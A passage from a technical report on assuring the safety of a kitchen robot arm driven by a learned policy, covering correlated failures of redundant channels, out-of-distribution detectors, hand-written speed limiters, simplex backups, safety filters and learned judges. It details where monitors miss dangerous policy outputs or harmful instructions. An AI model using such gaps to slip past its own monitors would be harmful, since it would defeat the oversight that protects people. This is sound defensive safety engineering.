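| 1.6, lowest exponent bit flipped | 0.4 m | 0.74 m/s | Yes | Trips | Disagrees |
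| 0.2, next exponent bit flipped | 0.4 m | 0.18 m/s | No | Trips | Disagrees |

The undamaged arm exceeds its speed limit whenever a person is between about 0.19 m and 0.5 m away, and neither the self-test nor the duplicate channel stops it. When the weight is changed to 0.2, the arm moves slowly enough with a person 0.4 m away, but both safeguards stop it. If a technician then reloads the released weights, the arm returns to its excessive speed of 0.42 m/s.

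The undamaged arm also passes the other diagnostics. The registers and the clock work, the program finishes on time, and it correctly computes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 as 0.42. A plausibility check that compares the motor's measured speed with the commanded speed finds that both are 0.42 m/s. If one of the sensor readings stored for the multiplication circuit's self-test is 0.4 m, the test expects the wrong speed, 0.42 m/s, and would reject an arm that moved at 0.25 m/s.

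Giving each channel its own distance sensor changes the result only when the sensor readings differ substantially. If the sensors read 0.40 m and 0.42 m, the channels command 0.42 and about 0.44 m/s, a difference that any practical comparison has to accept. If a cupboard door blocks one sensor so that it reads 2 m, its channel commands 1.7 m/s while the other commands 0.42 m/s, and the comparison stops the arm. The second sensor makes it possible to detect the blocked view, but it cannot show that 0.42 m/s is too fast.

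### Two channels with different programs

A second channel can reveal a mistake in the policy only if it contains something other than the same policy. Salay and colleagues recommended this for cars in 2017, using redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets. A disagreement between them would signal that one may have failed.

The idea comes from ordinary software, where engineers call it N-version programming. Several teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority result. With two programs, the system can only detect that they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two early uses in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The Airbus A310 ran two programs on different microprocessors to control its wing slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if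 their outputs stayed too far apart. A Swedish railway control system switched its signals to red when its two programs disagreed.

The benefit depends on how often the programs are wrong at the same time. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately, so they tested whether the failures are independent.

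Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who wrote 27 programs without discussing them with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

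Of the programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The students' locations made little difference. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times, and they failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if they failed independently.

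About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in borderline cases. More than one programmer also tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of 0° and forgot 180°. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical methods and geometry, not to the specification.

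The experiment used student programmers and one small problem, and its result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some supporters of N-version programming of describing the study inaccurately. They had originally concluded only that a system's reliability may be lower than the assumption of independence predicts, not that the method never works.

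### Some inputs are hard for everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained how programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs. They consider everyone who could have written a program to a given specification, and define the intensity of coincident errors, *q*(*x*), as the share of these programmers whose program fails on input *x*.

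If a manufacturer picks two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on *x* is *q*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(*q*),

where *p* is the average of *q*(*x*) and Var(*q*) is its variance, which measures how much *q*(*x*) differs from input to input. Independence predicts *p*². The prediction is right only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

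Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The difference arises because the coins share the condition, even though neither influences the other.

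The same reasoning applies to policies if training runs take the place of programmers. Suppose that in 99.9% of kitchen situations, one training run in 10,000 produces a policy that moves the arm too fast. In the remaining 0.1%, when someone reaches around a cupboard door, half of all runs produce such a policy. The average failure probability is about 0.0006. If their failures were independent, two separately trained policies would both fail in 0.36 situations per million, but the formula gives about 250 per million, roughly 700 times as many. When one policy fails, the other also fails in about 42% of cases.

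Adding channels helps less when they tend to fail on the same inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and the system may fail on at most one in a billion. A majority vote among five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but their assumed distribution of input difficulty requires 17. If a program is more likely than not to fail on some input, voting makes failure on that input more likely. For example, if 60% of training runs produced the swing around the door, a majority vote among three policies would move the arm too fast in about 65% of cases.

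*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model to programs that developers debug, and examines how testing makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. Adding the same 500 simulated cooks to the training data of both arm policies could make each policy more reliable but also more like the other.

### Measurements on programs and networks

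Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

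Many of the faulty programs shared one mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different agents.

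Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting eliminated the isolated faults, including those of a program that failed 10,469 times alone, but did almost nothing about a fault that two of the three programs shared.

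These agents wrote conventional programs. Studies of language models, the networks behind chatbots, directly measure how often trained networks make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models tested on questions that mostly had nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

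The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, but models from different companies could also share errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer to nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI models that build and test software, therefore recommends measuring independence and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes.

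A comparison between channels misses an error when both are wrong in the same way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For four example pairs, the share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465, so comparing the answers would miss about 2% of the cases with an error for one pair and nearly half for another.

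How the appliance uses the models' answers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. An appliance that stopped at any disagreement would miss only errors on which all 15 models agreed, but it would also stop whenever one weak model was wrong, which would be too often to be practical.

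For networks that recognise images, researchers often use Cohen's κ, which *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) defines as

κ = (*P*_o − *P*_e) / (1 − *P*_e).

*P*_o is the share of inputs on which the two networks are either both right or both wrong, and *P*_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. A κ of 0 means that errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that the networks err on exactly the same inputs. If both have the same error rate *p*, rearranging the definition gives

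P(both wrong) = *p*² + κ*p*(1 − *p*).

This has the same form as Eckhardt and Lee's result, with κ*p*(1 − *p*) in place of the variance. When errors are rare, κ is therefore roughly the chance that one network is wrong when the other is.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found an average κ of 0.23 between different vision networks, about the same as between two monkeys. It attributes much higher values in earlier work to biases in how researchers converted the networks' internal signals into decisions. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), repeated runs of the same model on path-following images had a κ between 0.64 and 0.96. The tasks differ, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that a different network adds much more diversity than a second run of the same one.

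Suppose κ is 0.23 for two arm policies that each fail in one encounter out of 1,000. They then fail together in about 231 encounters per million, compared with one per million if their failures were independent. Comparing their speeds still reveals about 77% of the first policy's failures, provided the speeds differ by more than the tolerance. If the policies command 0.42 and 0.36 m/s and the tolerance is 0.1 m/s, the comparison detects no fault and the arm keeps moving, although both speeds are above the limit.

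A diverse second policy can therefore remove much of the danger and still leave the pair far less reliable than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. The figure of 0.23 comes from image recognition, and the overlap could be larger for two policies trained in the same simulator with the same penalties. ISO/IEC warns that repeated common observations steer a learned function away from rarer behaviours that still occur. This would affect both policies in the same places.

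A manufacturer also cannot easily prove that two policies rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable systems. Showing that two policies fail together less than once in a million encounters takes about 3 million encounters without a joint failure. Testing the pair as a single system would take the same number, so the manufacturer cannot justify less testing by assuming independence.

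Knight and Leveson suggest a better approach than hoping for diversity, which is to look for failure modes that several parts share and change the design to remove them, as hardware designers do. For the arm, this could mean training the second policy in another team's simulator, with a different kind of sensor and a separately written penalty. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) similarly looks for good combinations of input images and detection models.

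### Where the argument stops

The formal argument applies to every check that uses the policy itself as its reference. An engineer can identify such a check by imagining that the manufacturer replaced the weights θ with ones that always command full speed near people, then rebuilt the software, recomputed the checksum, copied the new weights to both channels and recorded new reference outputs. If the check would still pass, it cannot show whether the policy's outputs are dangerous.

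| Check | Result with weights that always command full speed near people |
|---|---|
| Register, clock and memory tests | Pass |
| Checksum over the weights | Passes |
| Watchdog and program sequence monitoring | Pass |
| Identical second channel | Agrees |
| Comparison with recorded outputs | Passes |
| Separately trained second policy | Disagrees, unless it makes the same error |
| Separate limit of 0.25 m/s near people | Trips |

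The argument does not apply to the separate limit, because its reference is a statement of the hazard. A supervisory limiter, a conventionally designed function that blocks actions outside such a limit, would stop the arm at 0.42 m/s regardless of why the policy output that speed. Burton's safety contract, which includes a guarantee about the output, has the same structure. The separately trained policy is an intermediate case, because its reference does not come from θ but is still a learned function, not a statement of the hazard.

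A separate check can also depend on the policy in ways that its designers overlook. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes software that processed a satellite catalogue and checked its results in two ways. Both checks imported the same table of constants, so no input could make them differ on the meaning of a status code. The paper contrasts this with N-version programming, where teams can at least interpret the specification differently. Going back to the catalogue's own definitions finally revealed the errors.

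The arm could have the same weakness. If the training penalty and a separate speed check both read "near means within 0.3 m" from one file, moving at 0.42 m/s at a distance of 0.4 m triggers neither. To be independent, the check needs its own code and a separate source for the distance threshold, such as the risk assessment of how quickly the arm can hurt a person.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

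Some safeguards use the training data as their reference. One, which Burton lists among the common ways of processing a model's outputs, suppresses the output when the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from. TR 5469 also has a section on detection mechanisms for switching from an AI component to something else.

A simple detector calculates a score *u*(*s*), such as the distance between the current sensor readings *s* and the most similar readings in the training set, and trips if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Replacing the policy's weights does not change *u*(*s*), so the detector passes the test with imagined weights, just as a checksum does. It would trip equally often on a safe policy and a dangerous one trained on the same data.

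Unlike a checksum, though, the detector can do better than its false-alarm rate, because the readings affect both the score and the danger. Policies tend to make more errors where training data is sparse. If *w* is the share of dangerous outputs that occur on unfamiliar readings and *c* is the chance that the detector recognises such readings, then

P(trip | dangerous output) = *wc* + (1 − *w*)α.

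If 60% of the arm's dangerous outputs follow unfamiliar readings, and the detector flags 95% of those readings with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it stops about 57% of the dangerous outputs. A checksum with the same false-alarm rate would stop 1% of them.

However, a false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for daily use. An arm that makes ten decisions a second for an hour a day makes 36,000 decisions, so it would have 360 false alarms a day. Limiting them to about one a month requires a rate of one in a million. The stricter threshold detects fewer unfamiliar readings, and the size of the drop depends on how far apart the scores of familiar and unfamiliar readings are. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 4 apart, *c* falls from 95% to 23%, and the detector stops about 14% of the dangerous outputs.

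Consecutive readings are similar, so in practice false alarms would come in clusters, and the calculation overestimates how often the arm stops. A designer could also require several alarms in a row before the arm stops, but its 0.3-second deadline leaves time for only three decisions.

The sensors also limit what the detector can flag as unfamiliar. A cook reaching around a cupboard door is rare in the training data, but if the policy receives only a distance, the reading of 0.4 m is the same as for a cook standing in the open. A camera image could show the difference, but it would also show more harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth, and the detector could stop the arm for those too.

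Other designs use the policy's own confidence. Burton suggests, as a possible requirement, that about 80% of the detections a model makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Confidence that meets this requirement is useful, but it comes from the same training as the output, so a model can still be confident and wrong. A policy that outputs only a speed has no confidence score unless its developers add one.

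Models also fail on ordinary inputs. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from a well-known test collection, and two of their models were both wrong on about 22% of them. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably flag few of these questions. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, models tended to fail on the same images in each run, and when two runs failed on an image, they often gave the same wrong answer.

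The policy that commands 0.8 × *d* + 0.1 has this problem too. A hand 0.4 m away is among the most common readings in any kitchen, and the training set may contain thousands of examples. The policy could still have learned to move at 0.42 m/s there if the developers set the speed penalty too low to outweigh the benefit of finishing sooner. Adding more examples of hands at 0.4 m would not correct this, and it would make the detector even less likely to trip because the reading would be more common in the training set.

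## What can stop such an output, and which hazards escape it?

A supervisory limiter can stop the undamaged arm at 0.42 m/s because it compares the arm's motion with a statement of the hazard instead of with the policy. It repeats three steps:

1. Sensors measure the quantities that define the hazard. For the kitchen arm, these are its speed and the distance to the nearest person. For a heater it is temperature, and for a gripper it is force.
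2. A short, hand-written program compares the measurements with limits that engineers took from a source other than the policy, such as the risk assessment.
3. If a measurement is outside its limit, the program replaces the policy's action with a permitted one or puts the appliance in its safe state.

For the arm, the replacement can be very simple. If *a* is the speed that the policy commands and *d* is the distance in metres, the motor receives

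*a*′ = min(*a*, 0.25) if *d* ≤ 0.5, and *a*′ = *a* otherwise.

At a distance of 0.4 m, the policy commands 0.42 m/s and the motor receives 0.25 m/s.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) suggests checking either the learned component's output or the feedback from the actuator, which here is the motor. A check on the output acts before the arm moves, but a check on the measured speed also catches a motor drive that runs faster than its command. Lowering the command may not help in that case, so the limiter needs its own way to apply the brakes.

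### Sensing and braking time

The simple rule acts only when a person is within half a metre, but an arm moving at 1 m/s cannot slow down instantly. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor and program take 0.1 seconds to react, the brakes slow the arm by 5 m/s every second, and the person is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. Slowing from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s then takes 0.15 seconds. In the full 0.25 seconds, the person covers 0.375 m and the arm about 0.19 m. To slow the arm before the gap closes to half a metre, the limiter therefore has to start when the person is still about 1.07 m away.

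In general, with arm speed *v*, walking speed *u*, reaction time *t* and braking rate *b*, the starting distance is

*D* = 0.5 + (*v* + *u*)*t* + (*v*² − 0.25²)/(2*b*) + *u*(*v* − 0.25)/*b*.

Each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.25 m to the distance at which the limiter must start. If a camera and its software took 0.5 seconds to react, that distance would be about 2 m, and in a small kitchen the arm would move slowly whenever anyone was in the room.

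The cook behind the cupboard door is a harder case. If a hand appears 0.3 m from the arm and moves towards it at 1.5 m/s, they collide after about 0.12 seconds, while the arm is still moving at 0.9 m/s. Lowering the arm's speed limit around visible people does not help, so the engineers have to treat the hidden space as if somebody were in it, for example by fitting a switch to the door and capping the speed at 0.25 m/s while the door is open. The arm then works more slowly whenever someone leaves the cupboard open.

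### A simple backup controller

Stopping is not always safe, because an arm carrying a pan of hot oil may drop the pan if it loses power or spill the oil if it brakes hard. Engineers can then use a simplex architecture, in which hand-written logic switches control from a complex controller, here the trained policy that normally runs the arm, to a simple backup. The backup might only slow the arm gently, keep the pan level and wait.

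The switch has to come while the backup can still succeed. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use a definition from control theory that makes this condition precise. Let ℓ(*s*) be a safety margin that is negative when the arm is in a dangerous state *s*. Leaving out a discount factor, the value of a state is

*V*(*s*) = max over all policies of (the smallest ℓ that occurs from *s* onwards).

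If *V*(*s*) is zero or more, at least one way of acting keeps the arm safe from then on. If it is negative, every way of acting leads to a violation. Tayal and Nambi use an estimate of this value to train a policy. A simplex architecture has only one backup, so engineers have to calculate the smallest margin that occurs when that backup takes over.

Suppose the arm is moving at 1 m/s and must stay 0.1 m from a stationary hand, and the backup brakes at only 1 m/s² to keep the oil in the pan. Stopping takes 0.5 m, so the backup must start braking at least 0.6 m from the hand. If the policy makes ten decisions a second and controls the arm for one more decision, the arm travels another 0.1 m, so the logic must switch to the backup at 0.7 m. If it waited until the arm broke the speed limit at 0.5 m, the pan would stop just as it reached the hand. With an emergency brake at 5 m/s², the logic could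 wait until 0.3 m, but the pan might throw hot oil.

The logic also needs a rule for returning control. It might wait until everyone has been more than 1.5 m away for a few seconds, so that the arm doesn't alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

### The limiter becomes the safety function

Once a limiter stops the arm's fast swings, the cook's safety depends on the limiter. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers can treat a learned component as not safety-related if the monitor is sufficiently independent of it, but must develop the monitor to the integrity level the component would otherwise have needed. By the same reasoning, the Class B or C requirements would move from the arm's network to a few lines of ordinary code. The development rules suit such code well, because a reviewer can compare 0.25 m/s with the risk assessment and a tester can try distances of 0.49 m and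 0.51 m.

Hardware diagnostics cannot detect a dangerous policy, but the limiter needs them. One flipped bit could raise its limit from 0.25 to 1.0 m/s, and nobody would notice while the policy commanded only slow movements. Suppose the policy commands a dangerous swing once in 10,000 hours in a stated mix of homes, and the limiter's hardware fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Over a life of 10,000 hours without tests, the limiter is out of action 0.05% of the time on average. In a fleet of 100,000 arms that each run 1,000 hours a year, the policy would command 10,000 dangerous swings a year, about five of them while the limiter had failed. If each arm tests its limiter every hour, that falls to about one swing in 2,000 years across the fleet.

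This calculation covers only hardware faults. A limiter whose limit was wrongly entered as 1.0 m/s would still pass its self-tests, like the air fryer with the wrong cut-out temperature.

The limiter and the policy can also fail together. Morikawa and Matsubara require an analysis of common causes and of failures that spread from one part to the other. If both use the same camera and the pan blocks its view, the policy speeds up and the limiter permits the increase. A separate distance sensor avoids this if the pan cannot block that sensor too. The limiter also needs memory that the network's program cannot overwrite, and a power supply whose failure leaves the brakes on.

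### Safety filters on robot policies

A limiter that stops the arm near every object would make it useless in a crowded kitchen. Roboticists therefore often use a safety filter, which changes the policy's action as little as possible. One common method is a control barrier function. It defines a margin *h* that is positive in safe states, and allows only actions that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

The closer the margin is to zero, the more slowly it may shrink. Suppose a glass is stationary, *h* is the arm's distance from it minus 5 cm, and α is 2 per second. The arm may approach at no more than 2*h* per second, which is 0.4 m/s at a distance of 25 cm and 0.1 m/s at 10 cm. If the policy commands 0.3 m/s towards the glass, the filter leaves this unchanged at 25 cm and reduces it to 0.1 m/s at 10 cm. The filter does not limit movement away from the glass.

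Several groups have tested such filters on vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and output the robot's movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulated test with 16 tabletop tasks and obstacles near the target object or in the robot's path. A second model, which can interpret images, identifies the most dangerous obstacle. The system then fits an ellipsoid around that obstacle and filters the gripper's movements.

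Across 1,600 runs, the filter raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. The robot also completed more tasks, partly because it no longer knocked objects over and blocked its own way. On long tasks with several stages, however, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, from which the policy may not recover.

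Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended the protection to the whole arm and any object it holds. They also reran the earlier filter under their own conditions and gave it the obstacle's correct name. The filter in Agarwal (2026), *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, follows one moving object and protects the gripper, wrist and forearm. The table shows the results with and without a filter. All these experiments used versions of the same policy, π0.5, except that the small physical arm ran its own fixed copy.

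| Test | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, gripper only | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | – |
| The same filter, rerun by Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9% → 27.0% | 49.1% → 68.1% | 18.3% → 54.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, whole arm and held object | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Agarwal, moving hazards in simulation | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
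| Agarwal, physical arm | 11 of 16 → 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 → 11 of 16 | – |

The whole-arm filter allowed far fewer collisions than the gripper filter, but the share of tasks completed without a collision was about the same. In the tests that varied the target object, the whole-arm filter reduced the share of tasks completed from 49.5% to 39.0%. The policy sometimes kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. But the share completed without a collision nearly doubled in those tests, from 20.8% to 38.2%.

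The collision rates fell sharply, but they are still high for a kitchen. Agarwal counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, so the rates include light contact. When only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard counts, the rate falls from 53.9% to 13.2%. The obstacles were household objects moving at 5 cm per second, much more slowly than a hand. The filter updates the hazard's position every fifth control step, or every 0.25 seconds. A hand moving at 1.5 m/s would travel almost 40 cm between updates.

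Wilkinson and colleagues describe two reasons their system can fail to avoid a fast obstacle. The map lags behind, so the obstacle appears in the wrong place, and even with a perfect map, the robot may be unable to move out of the way quickly enough. When Agarwal's filter finds no action that satisfies all its constraints, it executes the policy's original action. A simplex backup would be a better choice for an appliance.

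The mathematics guarantees safety only if the filter receives correct information about the kitchen. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to errors in identifying or locating the obstacle, and Agarwal found that the filter guarded the wrong object in six of 624 runs. Wilkinson and colleagues treat every occupied space as an obstacle, so a trained detector has to exclude the objects that the arm should touch. In all three systems, the comparison with the limit is hand-written, but some of its input comes from learned components. A plain distance sensor and a cupboard switch would be more independent, though less capable.

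The filter can also be learned. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that receive their constraints in words. These filters reduced collisions compared with no filter, but collisions were still frequent in grabbing and wiping tasks when the filters estimated obstacle positions from camera images. Giving the filters the exact positions increased task completion, with a similar or lower collision rate.

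### Constraints in training

Instead of correcting a policy while it runs, developers can include safety in its training. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a method called SafeVLA, which trains a policy to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ*c*ₜ] ≤ *d*.

Here *r*ₜ is the reward for the task at step *t*, *c*ₜ is the safety cost, γ discounts later steps, *d* is the budget, and E means the average over runs. Each kind of safety cost has its own budget. If each collision adds 1 to the safety cost, the budget is 0.01, and later steps are not discounted, a policy that collides once in 100 runs satisfies the constraint.

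Tayal and Nambi argue that a penalty on the average cost lets occasional critical violations through and can make the policy too cautious everywhere else. Their method estimates whether the robot can still remain safe from its current state. If it can, training rewards only progress on the task; otherwise, training aims only at returning to safety. Averaged over five navigation and manipulation tests, this method reduced the cumulative safety cost by 57% and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. The safety estimate comes from another model's scores of camera images, so errors in those scores can carry over into the policy.

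Better training examples can also help. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations. More varied training led to safer movements, but the models still often failed at their tasks because they chose poor paths or misunderstood what to do.

These methods can reduce how often a limiter has to act, but they cannot replace it. The constraint exists only in the finished weights, so there is no separate check if training did not cover a case such as the cook behind the cupboard door. A manufacturer could combine these methods with a limiter, which would probably stop fewer tasks if the policy already slowed down near people.

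### Hazards that depend on meaning

A limiter can act only on quantities that its sensors measure. Some hazards have no such quantity.

| Situation | What a limiter could measure |
|---|---|
| The arm swings a pan past the cook | Speed and distance |
| The gripper squeezes a finger | Force |
| Oil overheats on the stove | Temperature |
| The arm hands a knife to a child | No physical quantity that reliably separates this from handing a spoon to an adult |
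| The arm pours one cleaning product into another | Nothing before a reaction starts |
| The arm throws a ring in the bin | Weight and position, which do not show the ring's value |

Engineers can sometimes remove such a hazard by physically restricting what the arm can access. They can keep cleaning products in a cupboard that the arm cannot open, or block its access to the knife drawer. Such restrictions are easy to check, but they also prevent some useful tasks, such as handing a knife to the cook.

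Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, measured how trained policies behave when only the meaning of a task changes. They built pairs of tasks that require almost the same movement, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby. They trained a policy only on safe tasks and tested it on a physical arm, with 100 trials per condition. The policy completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. For the handover, the rates were 89% and 82%. A speed limiter would not stop the arm from handing over a knife slowly.

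They then added an equal number of refusal demonstrations, in which the robot approaches the objects and returns to its starting position. The completion rate for dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while the rate for safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%. In simulation, the same training worked less well when the safe and dangerous versions of a task looked or sounded very similar.

A robot may fail to complete a dangerous task because it refused or because it dropped the knife on the way. In simulation, Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded when the robot came so close to completing the task that harm was imminent. Refusal training reduced these cases from 61% to 6% for the same type of policy, so clumsiness alone does not explain the low completion rate.

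Chen and colleagues also tested a judge, a separate vision-language model that checks the scene and the instruction and can keep the robot from moving. On average, it recognised 77% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly stopped 10% of the safe ones. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but no property hazards, such as throwing away valuables. In the fire category, it also stopped a third of the safe tasks. Because the safe tasks were designed to resemble dangerous ones, false alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary use.

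Some instructions are dangerous only because of their purpose. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested guards that read the instruction before the robot acts. When an instruction only implied a harmful purpose, the guards flagged at most 6% of cases, while people recognised 82%. Adjusting the guards to robot instructions helped, but most of them still had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions to bring the share of missed runs below half.

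A judge may also be too slow. Chen and colleagues refreshed theirs about every 20 control steps, which would be every two seconds on an arm that makes ten decisions a second, and an arm moving at 1 m/s could travel 2 m in that time. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off between delay and accuracy in models that watch for unsafe household actions, and proposes a layered monitor to improve it. A slow judge can still stop a dangerous task before it begins, but it is less likely to stop one that becomes dangerous midway, for example when a child walks up while the arm is holding a knife.

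### Does a learned monitor only move the problem?

The judge is also a trained network, so self-tests cannot detect when it misclassifies a child as an adult. Adding another judge raises the same question. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) explains that ordinary monitors use rules to detect problems such as a software crash, whereas predicting when a learned model will be wrong is "different in nature". Methods that estimate a model's uncertainty can also take a lot of computation. One for a steering network needed 128 runs of the network, which would take 1.28 seconds at 10 milliseconds each.

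The reply is that a monitor can be imperfect and still prevent harm. If *p* is the chance that the policy carries out a dangerous task and *m* is the chance that the judge misses it, the remaining risk is

P(harm) = *p* × *m*.

The judge's miss rate, *m*, must be measured on the dangerous tasks that the policy actually carries out. With the figures from Chen and colleagues, a policy trained only on safe tasks has *p* = 39.6%. If the judge misses 23% of the dangerous tasks this policy carries out, the remaining risk is about 9%. For the policy with refusal training, the same calculation gives 0.4% × 23%, or about 0.09%. But if the policy's remaining failures are all ones that the judge also misses, *m* is 1 and the judge does not reduce the risk.

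Chen and colleagues found that their two safeguards, a judge and refusal training, fail in different ways, which supports the reply. The judge caught no property hazards, but the physical arm with refusal training threw away no valuables in 100 trials. That arm completed a dangerous task only twice in 500 trials, once at an electrical outlet and once with cleaning products. In its own test, the judge recognised all the electrical hazards and 73% of the chemical ones, so the two safeguards together would probably have stopped at least one of these actions. Two events are too few, however, to estimate how often both safeguards would fail.

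Morikawa and Matsubara go further and suggest that wrong outputs from three or more redundant learned components might count as a "safe fault", meaning a combination so unlikely that no further measure is needed. They require the components to work independently, with different inputs or with different models, training data and development teams. Since separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs, a manufacturer would have to measure how often the components fail together before relying on this argument.

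The manufacturer can allow the judge to refuse a task or lower the arm's speed limit, but not to raise the limit or switch off the limiter. A wrong judgment may then prevent a task from being completed, but the arm still cannot swing a pan past the cook at 1 m/s. When the judge stops a task midway, it should pass control to the backup controller, because the arm may be holding hot oil. If the judge misses a hazard involving the knife or the cleaning products, no hand-written limit will prevent the harm unless the engineers have kept those items out of the arm's reach.

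## How can an appliance with a learned policy be assessed today?

For each hazard of the kitchen arm, the manufacturer can argue that the policy is Class A, meaning that nobody relies on it for safety, and use a conventional function such as the speed limiter for protection. Or it can rely on the policy for safety, which makes the weights the safety function and means they need Class B or C evidence. Assessors have detailed rules for the limiter but very few for the weights.

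### A Class A policy beside a conventional limiter

IEC's *Amendment 1* (2025) to the appliance standard defines the terms used in the limiter argument. Safety-related software implements safety functions, and non-safety-related software serves only functional purposes. On this argument, the limiter is safety-related and the policy is not. Partitioning separates the software into modules, so that the limiter and the policy interact through defined data interfaces. On a shared processor, IEC's examples of separation include separate routines, timing and error checking, and dedicated memory.

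The amendment also defines communication software, which connects the appliance to public networks. An arm that downloads new weights needs such software, so an assessor would want to know that a download cannot also overwrite the limiter.

Together with the development rules in Annex R, these definitions suggest what an assessor would ask to see:

- a list of the software modules that marks each one as safety-related or not
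- a description of the interface, for example that the policy may write one number, the requested speed, and that the limiter reads the distance sensor itself
- evidence that the network's program cannot write to the limiter's memory
- measurements showing that the limiter runs on time while the network is computing
- the requirements, design, code, tests and fault checks for the limiter

Timing evidence is easy to overlook. Suppose the limiter must run every 10 milliseconds and one pass through the network takes 80 milliseconds. If the network's program blocks interrupts throughout that pass, the limiter cannot run, and an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 8 cm unchecked.

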